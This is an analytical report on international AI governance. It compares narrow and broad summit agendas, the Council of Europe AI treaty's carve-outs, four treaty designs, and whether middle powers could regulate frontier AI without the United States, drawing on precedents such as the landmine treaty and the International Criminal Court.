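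Some countries have not chosen a side. Kazakhstan signed the agreement for WAICO, the Chinese organisation, and also joined the American-led Pax Silica. Kenya, a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, joined WAICO without having to leave that narrow technical group. For such countries, membership has few drawbacks and may bring in training or equipment.

The United States is also offering these governments more than safety talks. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios called America the only AI superpower "willing and able to truly empower partner nations" and promised them infrastructure they would own. The United States and China are competing largely over who will supply technology, and most countries can buy from both. China can easily argue against a safety agenda that leaves out capacity-building, but the evidence that this has changed any government's choice is weak.

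### Who small meetings leave out, and what they produce

The narrow summits attracted criticism from the start. Before Bletchley, more than a hundred organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, complained in an open letter to the British prime minister that the summit had marginalised the people most affected by AI. A year later, when the AI safety institutes first met, New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) argued that governments' technical experts needed to work with civil society, universities and business, including in the Global South.

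Inviting only a few countries raises a question of fairness, and it can also leave problems undetected. Someone who works with victims might learn within days that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa, or that criminals in Manila have found a new use for voice cloning. A testing team in London is unlikely to discover either.

Larger meetings don't necessarily fix this. According to Global Network Initiative's *GNI MAP AI Geneva Event Report*, people who attended workshops around the Geneva meeting complained of "symbolic inclusion", meaning they could speak but couldn't tell whether anything they said affected the outcome. The number of countries taking part has grown a great deal since Bletchley, but Britain chose whom to invite to that meeting, so the growth doesn't prove that the newcomers had been avoiding a narrower agenda.

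Defenders of small meetings can point to the specific commitments they have produced. At Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes the G7's 2023 code of conduct, which covers testing for biological threats and for models that can copy themselves. No broad declaration since then has been as demanding of developers.

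Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued for small groups. He told Perrigo that frontier AI comes from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so "you don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in". His argument is reasonable when the question is who can make a developer stop training a model, but it is less convincing for harms that occur where people use AI.

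The successes also probably owe more to the willingness of the companies that build the models to commit themselves than to a narrow agenda. Seoul's official agenda already included innovation and inclusion alongside safety, and the companies still made their promises. Kraus quotes a former White House adviser who said the G7 code was "built heavily upon" promises that companies had already given Joe Biden's government.

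### Did wider agendas push safety out?

Safety did lose its central place as the summits grew. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* reports that discussion of AI risks was sidelined in Paris. In New Delhi, the Indian government announced voluntary "frontier AI commitments" on sharing data about how people use AI and improving its performance in neglected languages. Perrigo notes that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate on risk.

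Seeking more signatures can weaken a text. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters "We are just trying to maximize the number" when he had more than 70 signatories and hoped for over 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). A host with that aim will tend to remove any sentence that might deter a signatory, and a specific duty on frontier developers would be an obvious candidate. Analysts cited in the same report expected few concrete commitments because of the summit's broad focus, though they also called the promises at earlier summits vague.

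If breadth were the main cause, safety should have survived in small groups with short agendas. It didn't.

| Text | Who produced it | Agenda | Content on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | G7 | Conduct of advanced AI developers | Tests for biological threats and self-copying models |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 AI companies | Severe risks | Limits beyond which development or release stops |
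| G7 statement on AI, 2025 | G7 | Adoption, energy, small businesses | Almost none |
| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | AI companies | Usage data, languages | No overt mention of earlier work on risks |
| UN scientific panel's report, 2026 | 40 experts from every UN region | Seven domains | Warning that safeguards are falling behind |
| UN co-chairs' summary, 2026 | Two ambassadors, after talks among 163 delegations | Development, divides, rights, cooperation | No heading of its own |

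The two G7 texts offer the clearest comparison because the members are the same. In June 2025 the group issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, Kraus found, never uses the word "safety". The main concerns it lists are the strain on power grids and the risk of missing the technological revolution. The seven rich governments wrote a fairly short agenda and devoted it to AI adoption, even though the G7 had not admitted any developing countries or added a long list of social subjects.

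Other small groups moved in the same direction. NATO adopted a plan to bring new technologies into use within 24 months and, according to the plan's summary, accepts some risk in exchange for speed. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, AI companies promised to protect elections from AI-made deception, but the promise expired that year and nobody replaced it at the next conference. During the New Delhi summit, the United States and India published a two-country declaration calling for an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

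Kraus attributes much of the change to Trump's return, since other leaders had reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington over AI while they were negotiating with it over tariffs and Ukraine. But France had changed its position earlier. In 2022 it proposed that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French AI company Mistral had raised €105 million, and a co-founder who had been a French minister had warned that the Act could kill the company. Governments that hoped to have leading AI companies of their own became less interested in restraining them.

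A broad agenda can also include strong language on safety if its drafters want it. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution combined safety with development and rights, and the UN panel covered seven domains without leaving out severe risks.

The broad agenda probably still made the retreat from frontier risks easier. A host that had lost interest in those risks could fill several days with health care, farming and languages, and few delegations would complain. At a meeting devoted to severe risks, leaving them out would have been obvious. This is an advantage of a narrow agenda, but only if governments agree to hold such a meeting.

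By June 2026, AI safety was partly back on the G7's agenda. In Évian, the leaders discussed child safety and sharing information about AI incidents, though their texts did not mention the process that produced the 2023 code. The G7 had the same members as in 2025, and the summit covered far more than AI.

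## Can one arrangement keep both the United States and a wide membership?

Governments have alternatives to a single agenda for everybody. They can hold separate talks for separate groups, exempt activities that a reluctant state wants to protect, start with one subject and add others later, or let each state pick the duties it accepts. Diplomats have used or proposed all four designs, for AI or for older problems, and the designs fail in different ways.

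### Two tracks

In a proposal written shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Velasco and colleagues suggested dividing the programme of the AI summits into two tracks. A core track would deal with the governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders, and an open track would deal with how AI can serve the public. They worried that a summit on the safety of advanced AI alone would seem preoccupied with dangers, and that one on AI in general would get caught up in other disputes, such as how to regulate social media.

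Countries would qualify for the core track by criteria such as their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, supply of experts and domestic regulation. On that basis, the memo suggests 16 members, all of which attended Bletchley: Australia, Britain, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The other 13 Bletchley participants, including Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, could have joined only the open track.

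The core members would largely run the series. They would choose the hosts, set the core agenda and help decide whom to invite to the open track. The memo recommends rotating hosts between regions, but only core members could bid to host, so no summit could take place in Africa or Latin America unless the membership changed.

A small meeting with no legal duties and a text without chapters on labour or culture would appeal to Washington. Other governments would get a place to discuss access and public benefits, but the host would set the agenda. Velasco and colleagues argue for a clear scope, which they say partly explains the Montreal Protocol's success. But the Kyoto Protocol had an equally clear scope, and the United States never ratified it.

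The design suits a United States that wants to discuss the safety of advanced AI and little else, but US decisions since then don't fit that description. A separate core text would probably not have won over JD Vance in Paris. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about subjects for the open track, but declined to back the International AI Safety Report, which is the natural source of evidence for the core track. Given two tracks, it might well have avoided the core one, meant for the leading AI powers, and joined the open one, meant for everybody else.

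The proposal's chances have improved since September 2026, when six American companies promised the kind of outside audits that a core text could recommend. But the core group would include China, and this administration has preferred to discuss AI risks with China bilaterally.

### Is the open track a consolation prize?

Governments outside the core group could reasonably complain that they hear speeches while the core group makes the decisions. They would have some grounds, since the memo recommends concentrating political declarations on the core track. A government that was a full participant at Bletchley would now be told the results instead of helping to decide them.

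Velasco and colleagues reply that a small group reaches concrete agreements more easily, that poorer countries already take part in global institutions with a broader remit, and that the open track could still produce results. The second point is the weakest, because it amounts to telling those countries to take their concerns elsewhere, and China would gladly offer them an alternative.

A second track for countries outside the core group would be a consolation prize only if it offered them nothing useful. Rwanda's health ministry may gain more from a funded programme that tests medical chatbots in Kinyarwanda than from a seat in a debate about training runs. Countries could judge whether the offer was serious by how much money came with it and when. For example, the core members could agree that their text takes effect only once a capacity-building fund reaches a certain size.

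Even a generous fund would not satisfy countries that want a say in decisions. Reserving three or four core seats for regions without a member would help, and a group of 20 could still negotiate. The United States might accept these seats more easily than the fund, because extra participants in a meeting that makes no law would place almost no burden on it.

### Carve-outs: how the Council of Europe kept the Americans

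In 2022 the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, began work on a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part as observers without a vote. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) draws on interviews about the negotiation and finds that the United States and the European Commission still dominated it.

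The biggest dispute was over whether binding rules should cover private companies. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept such rules only for governments' use of AI, including work that contractors do for public agencies. Congress had passed no general AI law, and Joe Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. As it often does, the United States was therefore willing to accept international rules that roughly matched its domestic ones.

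European officials wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out, while the Americans wanted companies covered only if a state opted in. Either rule would have let a state exempt its companies, but an opt-out would have forced the United States to exempt them openly from a human rights treaty. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the talks stalled in January 2024, with the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan threatening not to sign.

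The final wording mostly gives the Americans what they wanted. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from private companies' AI. A party can do this by applying the treaty's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, point out that neither the treaty nor its official commentary explains what those other measures could be.

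The two sides swapped roles on national security. According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because governments that abuse human rights, such as China, would then have to accept limits on their security services or stay out. The EU's member states had just insisted on exempting national security from the EU's AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The Americans gave way, so critics who blame Washington for all the treaty's gaps are wrong about this one, which is among the largest.

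The treaty also excludes national defence, and it excludes research on systems not yet available for use unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy.

Together these exemptions matter more for frontier AI than for AI in general. The treaty applies in full when a city government uses software to decide who gets welfare payments, but if a company in California trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer is private, the model is still in research and any military use falls outside the treaty. The treaty does require parties to exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about AI's effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. A future incident-reporting scheme could build on this requirement, but the words "as appropriate" let each government decide what to share.

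### Did the exemptions hollow it out?

During the negotiation, ARTICLE 19 and other civil society groups urged governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence, warning that the convention would otherwise have little substance. The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, later welcomed the finished draft but unanimously called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole".

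Companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM had sent representatives, but Hoxtell reports that corporate attendance dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft, another sign of how little the treaty would demand. American companies expected no new regulation from it, and European companies would have to obey the AI Act anyway.

The treaty's defenders can point to the obligations that remain. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it and challenge its decisions. Governments must assess risks, and each party must report on its compliance within two years of joining. PACE hoped that these reports and pressure from other members would strengthen the treaty over time. Norway has already declared that it will apply the principles to private companies.

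The exemptions persuaded the Biden administration to sign the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, together with the EU, Britain, Israel and others. More than two years later, the United States has not ratified it, and the Trump administration has shown no interest in following up. Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under Trump, who has also revoked the executive order behind the American negotiating position.

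By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the EU should join without its 27 member states. Under that plan, those three ratifications would have to come from the 15 other European signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

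The compromise has not brought in many developing countries either. Uruguay is the only signatory from Latin America, and no African state has signed. States that took no part in the drafting can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite them. For capacity-building, the Council has developed a voluntary method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, and in June 2025 it trained about 100 people from 30 countries to use it. But the treaty provides no fund for computing power or skills.

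The European opt-out proposal would have worked better with the United States absent. The strict rule would have applied to the remaining parties unless they chose to exempt their own companies. Under the American version, they keep a loophole made for a country that has not joined. Negotiators who offer an exemption to win over the United States could limit it to states that ratify the treaty and openly claim the exemption.

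### Starting narrow and widening later

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that institutions for frontier AI can grow step by step, as the nuclear regime did over decades. He imagines an international AI agency developing from the first government tests of frontier models. The network of AI safety institutes would develop further, governments would agree on safeguards at the summits, and monitoring and inspections would follow.

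Belfield's proposed incentive is access to chips. Only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced ones. This is imaginable because the supply is so concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies worldwide, while each of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with has between six and 59 manufacturers. But certification could be a barrier for developing countries, since those with no AI regulators would first need help to qualify.

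Belfield expected the existing structures to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" to close gaps. In the two years since, the United States has given up the chair of the testing network and the summits have moved away from frontier risks, so new institutions evidently don't grow unless governments want them to.

The nuclear regime began with a broad agenda, so it is a poor example for people who favour a narrow start, though they often cite it along with aviation and disease control. The International Atomic Energy Agency began in 1957 both to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Its inspections deepened over time, starting with small reactors in 1961 and extending to larger ones in 1964. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty then required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, and members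 agreed on still wider access in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Poorer countries were offered help before they faced most of the duties.

Disease control fits the claim much better, because its rules did grow from a narrow start, though this took more than a century and a frightening epidemic. In 1892, after four decades of conferences, European governments agreed on a convention that covered only cholera, and mainly ships passing through the Suez Canal. They added plague five years later. By 1951 the rules covered six diseases, but by the 1980s the list had shrunk to three, and the rules did not require governments to report AIDS, then a new disease. Governments agreed to report any health emergency that might spread across borders only after the SARS outbreak of 2003.

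In 2024 governments amended the International Health Regulations to add provisions on fair access to medical products and on financing for poorer countries. The Trump administration rejected the changes in July 2025, mainly on grounds of sovereignty, although the United States had accepted the regulations' reporting duties nearly two decades earlier.

At a conference in Chicago in 1944, governments agreed on a general convention for civil aviation, and its members later added standards on aircraft noise and security. They had much less success with commercial rights, such as permission for an airline to carry passengers between two foreign countries. A separate agreement on those rights attracted few members, and the United States gave notice in 1946 that it was leaving. Governments still negotiate most of these rights in deals between two countries. Common safety standards help every airline,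 whereas a new route for a foreign airline can take customers from a domestic one.

An AI agreement that began with incident reports between the United States and China could plausibly grow as disease reporting did. The two governments could report more kinds of incident as they learned to trust the channel, and then admit other countries. Capacity-building is a less natural next step, because by then the United States would have the warnings it wanted and would have little reason to pay for something else.

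A vague promise to widen the agreement later won't persuade poorer countries to wait. The founders could instead write the later stage into the original deal, for instance by letting the reporting system expire after five years unless they had also set up a training programme. But that would confirm the suspicions of senators who already distrust modest first steps, and could keep the United States from joining at all.

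### A framework with optional protocols

In the fourth design, states join a general framework that sets out common aims and regular meetings. Specific duties are in separate protocols, each binding only the states that accept it. An AI framework might have one protocol on incident reports, another on capacity-building and a third on protecting models from theft. Washington could reject a protocol on labour without leaving the framework, and other governments could adopt that protocol without waiting for Washington.

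The Council of Europe's AI treaty allows for this, since its preamble says that further instruments may supplement it. Changing the treaty itself would be much harder, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

Another Council of Europe treaty, the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, used this design and is one of the better examples of an agreement that kept both the United States and a wide membership. Some negotiators wanted it to ban racist material online, which raised free speech problems, particularly for the United States, so negotiators moved the subject into a separate protocol. The United States ratified the main convention in 2006 but did not join that protocol. In 2022 it signed a different protocol, on electronic evidence. The convention now has around 80 parties, including Brazil, Ghana, Nigeria and the Philippines.

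The Budapest Convention had a big advantage, because its main text contained duties that the United States valued and could largely meet under existing law. A framework for AI could instead end up like the climate convention, which the United States joined without ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. The AI framework might have 150 members, including the United States, while no country that builds frontier AI had joined its protocol on the technology.

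A minimum commitment would reduce this risk. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, which restricts mines and incendiary weapons among others, requires each member to accept at least two of its protocols. An AI framework could require incident reporting plus one other protocol that the member chooses. The reporting duty would have to be light enough for a small ministry to manage. Poorer countries would probably choose capacity-building as their other protocol, and the United States might choose protection of AI models.

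That rule alone would not pay for capacity-building, because the rich countries could all choose something else. Requiring them to accept the capacity-building protocol would bring back the cost that the design was meant to spare Washington. Washington might accept that cost if it could contribute in kind, such as with chips or cloud services from the administration's export programme, but this would tie the recipients to American suppliers.

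Legal form need not be an obstacle, because governments could write both the framework and the protocols as political commitments, which would avoid a separate Senate vote on each protocol. The Trump administration has already accepted different memberships for different subjects in Pax Silica, though it leads that project.

### The four designs compared

The table compares the designs against four of the administration's main conditions and the two things developing countries ask for most: help with capacity and a say in decisions.

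| | Two tracks | Carve-outs | Narrow start | Framework and protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign authority over US policy | Mostly met: the core group makes no law | Partly: members review each other's reports | Met at first | Met if each protocol needs separate consent |
| Little new for US companies | Depends on the core text | Met: each state decides how to treat companies | Met at first | Depends on the protocols it accepts |
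| Same duties for China | Possible: China would be a core member | Not in the Council of Europe's treaty | Met if the two countries start it | Only if China accepts the same protocols |
| Customers or allies for the US | A few, through the open track | Some allies, few customers | Few at first | Possible, through a protocol on technology |
| Capacity-building | Up to the host and donors | Some training | Later, if at all | Possible, if rich members must pay |
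| A say for developing countries | Weak without reserved seats | Equal for parties, but hard to join | Weak for years | Equal in the framework and in protocols they join |
| Likeliest failure | The US joins the wrong track | The US wins exemptions and never ratifies | It never widens | The US skips the protocol that matters |

The framework has the best chance of satisfying both groups, because neither has to accept the other's whole agenda. Two tracks would be quicker to set up, since the next summit host could try them without creating a new institution. Carve-outs look worst on the evidence so far, because everyone who joins the Council of Europe's treaty gets a weaker text and the United States can still stay out.

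China makes the framework harder to build for AI than it was for cybercrime. The Budapest Convention works without China and Russia because its members gain from helping each other's police even if rivals refuse. An AI protocol that restrained American developers but not Chinese ones would fail a condition that both this administration and Congress hold. So the most realistic first protocol is probably the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have already agreed to create. They would have to make it work between themselves and then let other governments join on the same terms. Neither has offered to do that.

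## Could other countries go ahead without the United States?

Other governments don't have to wait for that offer. On 22 September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that they want shared incident reporting and might place the new body under the UN. The group spans Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia but does not include the United States or China, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). The same day, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to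 control AI, Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

### Power over American companies

A coalition without the United States would still have some power over American companies, because they want to sell to its members. A government can ban the sale of a model until it has been tested for dangerous capabilities. The company must then comply, leave the market or make a separate version. Complying everywhere is usually cheapest when the rule concerns training or testing, because a separate version could mean training a frontier model twice. Rules about a finished product's answers have less effect abroad, because a company can filter them only in the country that requires it.

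The EU has already tried this, and it did not need an agreement with Washington. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is one way for companies to comply with the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The companies that signed already had their own safety policies, so it is hard to tell how much the code changed their behavior.

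Market rules also miss any model that a company doesn't sell. A developer could keep its most capable system in-house for research, and a loss of control could begin there even though the system had no European customers.

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that a country's companies should get access to global markets only if an international audit found that the country's regulations met global standards. American companies could then lose customers if US regulations fell short, which would give them a reason to lobby for regulation at home.

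Regional trade agreements are a more modest option. Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), a Chinese digest of an article from Australia's Lowy Institute, describes how the Southeast Asian group ASEAN is writing AI provisions into a digital trade agreement. A member that broke them would risk losing trade benefits, so the provisions would have more force than a voluntary pledge. But each region may write different rules, and companies would have to comply with all of them.

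Supporters of going ahead also want something ready in case Washington changes its mind. A serious accident could make an American president want an international agreement within weeks, and governments with a tested incident form and a draft agreement could respond much faster than those starting from nothing. Britain will have a chance to prepare when it takes over the G20 presidency from the United States. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests using the presidency to lead on preventing loss of control, but adds that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

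### What middle powers could do together

The most ambitious proposal is a binding treaty among middle powers to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would jointly increase penalties in steps, from stricter export controls to full economic isolation. Each new member would add to the economic losses from staying out. The idea is that one superpower would eventually join to avoid isolation, and the other would then be forced to join rather than be the last one outside.

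The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily meet the GDP threshold but have only about 9% of the world's population. They would need India or several other large developing countries to join, and those countries would probably ask for capacity-building in return. Even this single-subject treaty might therefore have to add capacity-building to take effect.

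Under other proposals, countries would gain influence by building AI or by helping the United States build it. University of Oxford's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project* describes a blueprint, co-written by Yoshua Bengio, for mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. A joint laboratory would give them expertise and a product they control. It would also add another frontier developer, so its effect on safety would depend on how carefully it worked.

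Forethought, a research group, recommends that democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea help the United States beat China and bargain for a share of the results. This could work with an administration that wants allies and customers. But it would speed up American AI development unless the allies made safety a condition of their help.

At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, experts discussed a middle-power coalition on AI safety that Canada might lead. One participant said, "We don't have the right chips right now", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. In the same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. Canada, a likely leader of the middle-power coalition, therefore seems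 to prefer one led by the United States.

Middle powers do have one strong means of pressure, because American companies depend on the Dutch firm ASML and Taiwan's TSMC for their chips. They also need memory chips, and MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, notes that two of the three main suppliers are South Korean. Anton Leicht told Perrigo that the concentration of AI development leaves no "forcing function" for a global conversation. In theory, the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could provide one by refusing to supply American data centres.

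Other countries almost certainly won't go ahead without the United States. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and ASML's chipmaking machines contain American parts that the United States could withhold. Even if new chip supplies stopped, the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years.

### Retaliation and the fear of China

The United States has several ways to punish a coalition that restrains American companies. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* cites 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups filed with US trade negotiators about foreign rules. A coalition could promise to share the cost of retaliation, but Washington can pressure members one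 at a time and offer each a reward for leaving. The designers of the middle-power treaty have considered heavy penalties for members that defect. Those might keep some governments in but would also discourage others from joining.

The other fear is that rules made without the United States would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind this fear before arguing against it. Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither races to build human-level AI and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

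They object that racing makes disasters more likely for the winner too, including loss of control and a war to stop the leader. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. These points can change a country's best choice. If the added danger reduced a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, a country that expected its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too. But American officials mostly talk as if the original payoffs were right, and other governments can do little to persuade them otherwise.

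A market rule is less open to this objection than a limit on training, because it would apply equally to Chinese and American products sold in member countries. But it would not cover Chinese products sold elsewhere, or anything that Chinese or American companies built for their own country's armed forces.

Limits on frontier training are the hardest measure to carry out without the United States. About three quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is there, so the coalition could limit only the rest. Researchers could move to countries without limits, and laboratories could open branches there. Research outside the coalition would also undermine its limits, since better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no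 state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone.

### Two plans for limits, and what happens if a major party leaves

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assume that the United States and China lead together. They estimate that an American pause alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their draft agreement therefore aims for worldwide membership, with the two countries as the first members of an executive council.

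The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². This is a severe limit, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise defeat the limit on computing.

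The council has to approve inspections of suspected sites by consensus, so either the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies and the coalition's monitoring data. These sources would probably reveal a large hidden data centre but could miss a small team working on algorithms.

A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large AI chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards, the remaining members could still use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

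If the United States left, it would have to give up most of the world's AI computing power. If it refused, a coalition now led by China would have to decide whether to attack American data centres. The threat of attack might deter a small country but isn't credible against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that exit terms are difficult to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions rather than give up its weapons. As one remedy, they suggest that American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's chip clusters so that either country could permanently shut down the other's, but the Senate seems very unlikely to approve this.

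*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that China and all the NATO states, including the United States, sign a similar limit on training. It also assumes that members can't switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. The proposed agreement lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation works out the conditions for safely raising the limit, which cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members can't agree on those conditions, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.

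The fixed term would make signing easier for governments worried about their sovereignty. It would also let companies prepare for the limit's end by buying chips and improving their methods.

Finke's notice period is only four months, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. The clause is meant to let members leave if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up and they need to stay ahead. If the United States stayed outside, it would be ahead from the first day, and any member could cite that as its reason to leave.

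International agreements have not always ended when the United States left them. In 2002 it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a deal with the Soviet Union that Russia had inherited, and the treaty ended. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice, but no other member has followed. The other members have kept the agreement going, though many are not meeting its requirements. By September 2025, only 57 of 194 had submitted the climate plans due that February.

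If the United States left, a limit on frontier training would probably end as the missile treaty did, since China would have little reason to hold back once American companies resumed training. A system for reporting incidents could survive, as the climate agreement has, because the remaining members would still learn from each other.

### Landmines and the International Criminal Court

The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines shows what can happen when other countries go ahead without the United States. Canada led the negotiations. The United States stayed out, mainly because it wanted to keep mines in Korea. More than 160 countries joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million mines.

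American behaviour moved partly into line with the treaty. The United States stopped making these mines in 1997 and has spent more than $5 billion on clearing mines and other explosives abroad since 1993. In 2014 Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula. But the American ban on exports dates from 1992, before the treaty, and the armed forces had hardly used the mines since the 1991 Gulf War, so not all of this restraint was due to the treaty. Presidents could also easily reverse the policy. Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020, Joe Biden restored them in 2022, and in 2024 Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

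The treaty has also had trouble keeping members. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving because they feared Russia, which never joined. Finke's withdrawal clause is meant for a similar situation, in which members leave because of what an outsider can do.

The International Criminal Court provoked a much stronger American reaction. The United States was one of seven countries that voted against its founding statute in 1998. The court can try people for crimes committed on a member's territory even if their own country hasn't joined, so it could in principle prosecute American soldiers. In 2002 Congress authorised the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans held by the court. Washington also persuaded about a hundred governments to promise not to hand Americans over, and cut military aid to some that refused.

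The United States later helped the court when the suspects were not from the United States or its close allies. It let the UN Security Council refer Darfur to the court in 2005, voted to refer Libya in 2011, and shared evidence about Russian crimes in Ukraine. But it has never accepted the court's authority over Americans. Trump imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 and 2025, and The Hague Insider reported in September 2026 that Washington was preparing what could be its most sweeping sanctions yet.

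The landmine treaty and the International Criminal Court both survived without the United States, and the court now has about 125 members. The United States reacted to them differently, probably in part because the treaty restricts only its members, while the court claims authority over outsiders. An agreement on how members use AI in their own hospitals would be closer to the landmine treaty. An international body that punished American developers for training runs in Texas would be closer to the court, and would need American cooperation to get evidence. Market rules fall in between, because they apply to American companies, but only to those that choose to sell abroad.

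Neither case suggests that a growing membership would persuade the United States to join. Nearly three decades of pressure have influenced American policy on landmines, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty banning them. A landmine treaty can achieve much without the United States, because every mine a member destroys makes someone safer, whereas a limit on superintelligence would fail if a single non-member built it.

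### Which subjects can go ahead

| Subject | Without the United States | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in hospitals, schools and police forces | Can govern it | Governments control their own public services |
| Safety of AI products on sale | Can govern it | Sellers must obey local law, though Washington may retaliate |
| Training, languages and other capacity-building | Can govern it | Donors and recipients can agree between themselves, though most of the chips are American |
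| Incident reporting | Can start it | Users and victims can report, but incidents inside American laboratories would be missing |
| Testing methods | Can start them | Experts can test models on sale, but need the developers' help to test unreleased ones |
| Verification technology | Can start it | Research can begin anywhere, but American data centres would have to install the results |
| Ban on using AI for biological weapons | Can start it | Members can police their own laboratories and DNA suppliers, but many of the most capable models are American |
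| Military AI | Can start it | Members can restrain their own forces, but not the American or Chinese ones |
| Limits on training or capability | Cannot govern them | Most frontier training happens in the United States |
| Unreleased models inside American companies | Cannot govern them | Only the American government can compel the companies |

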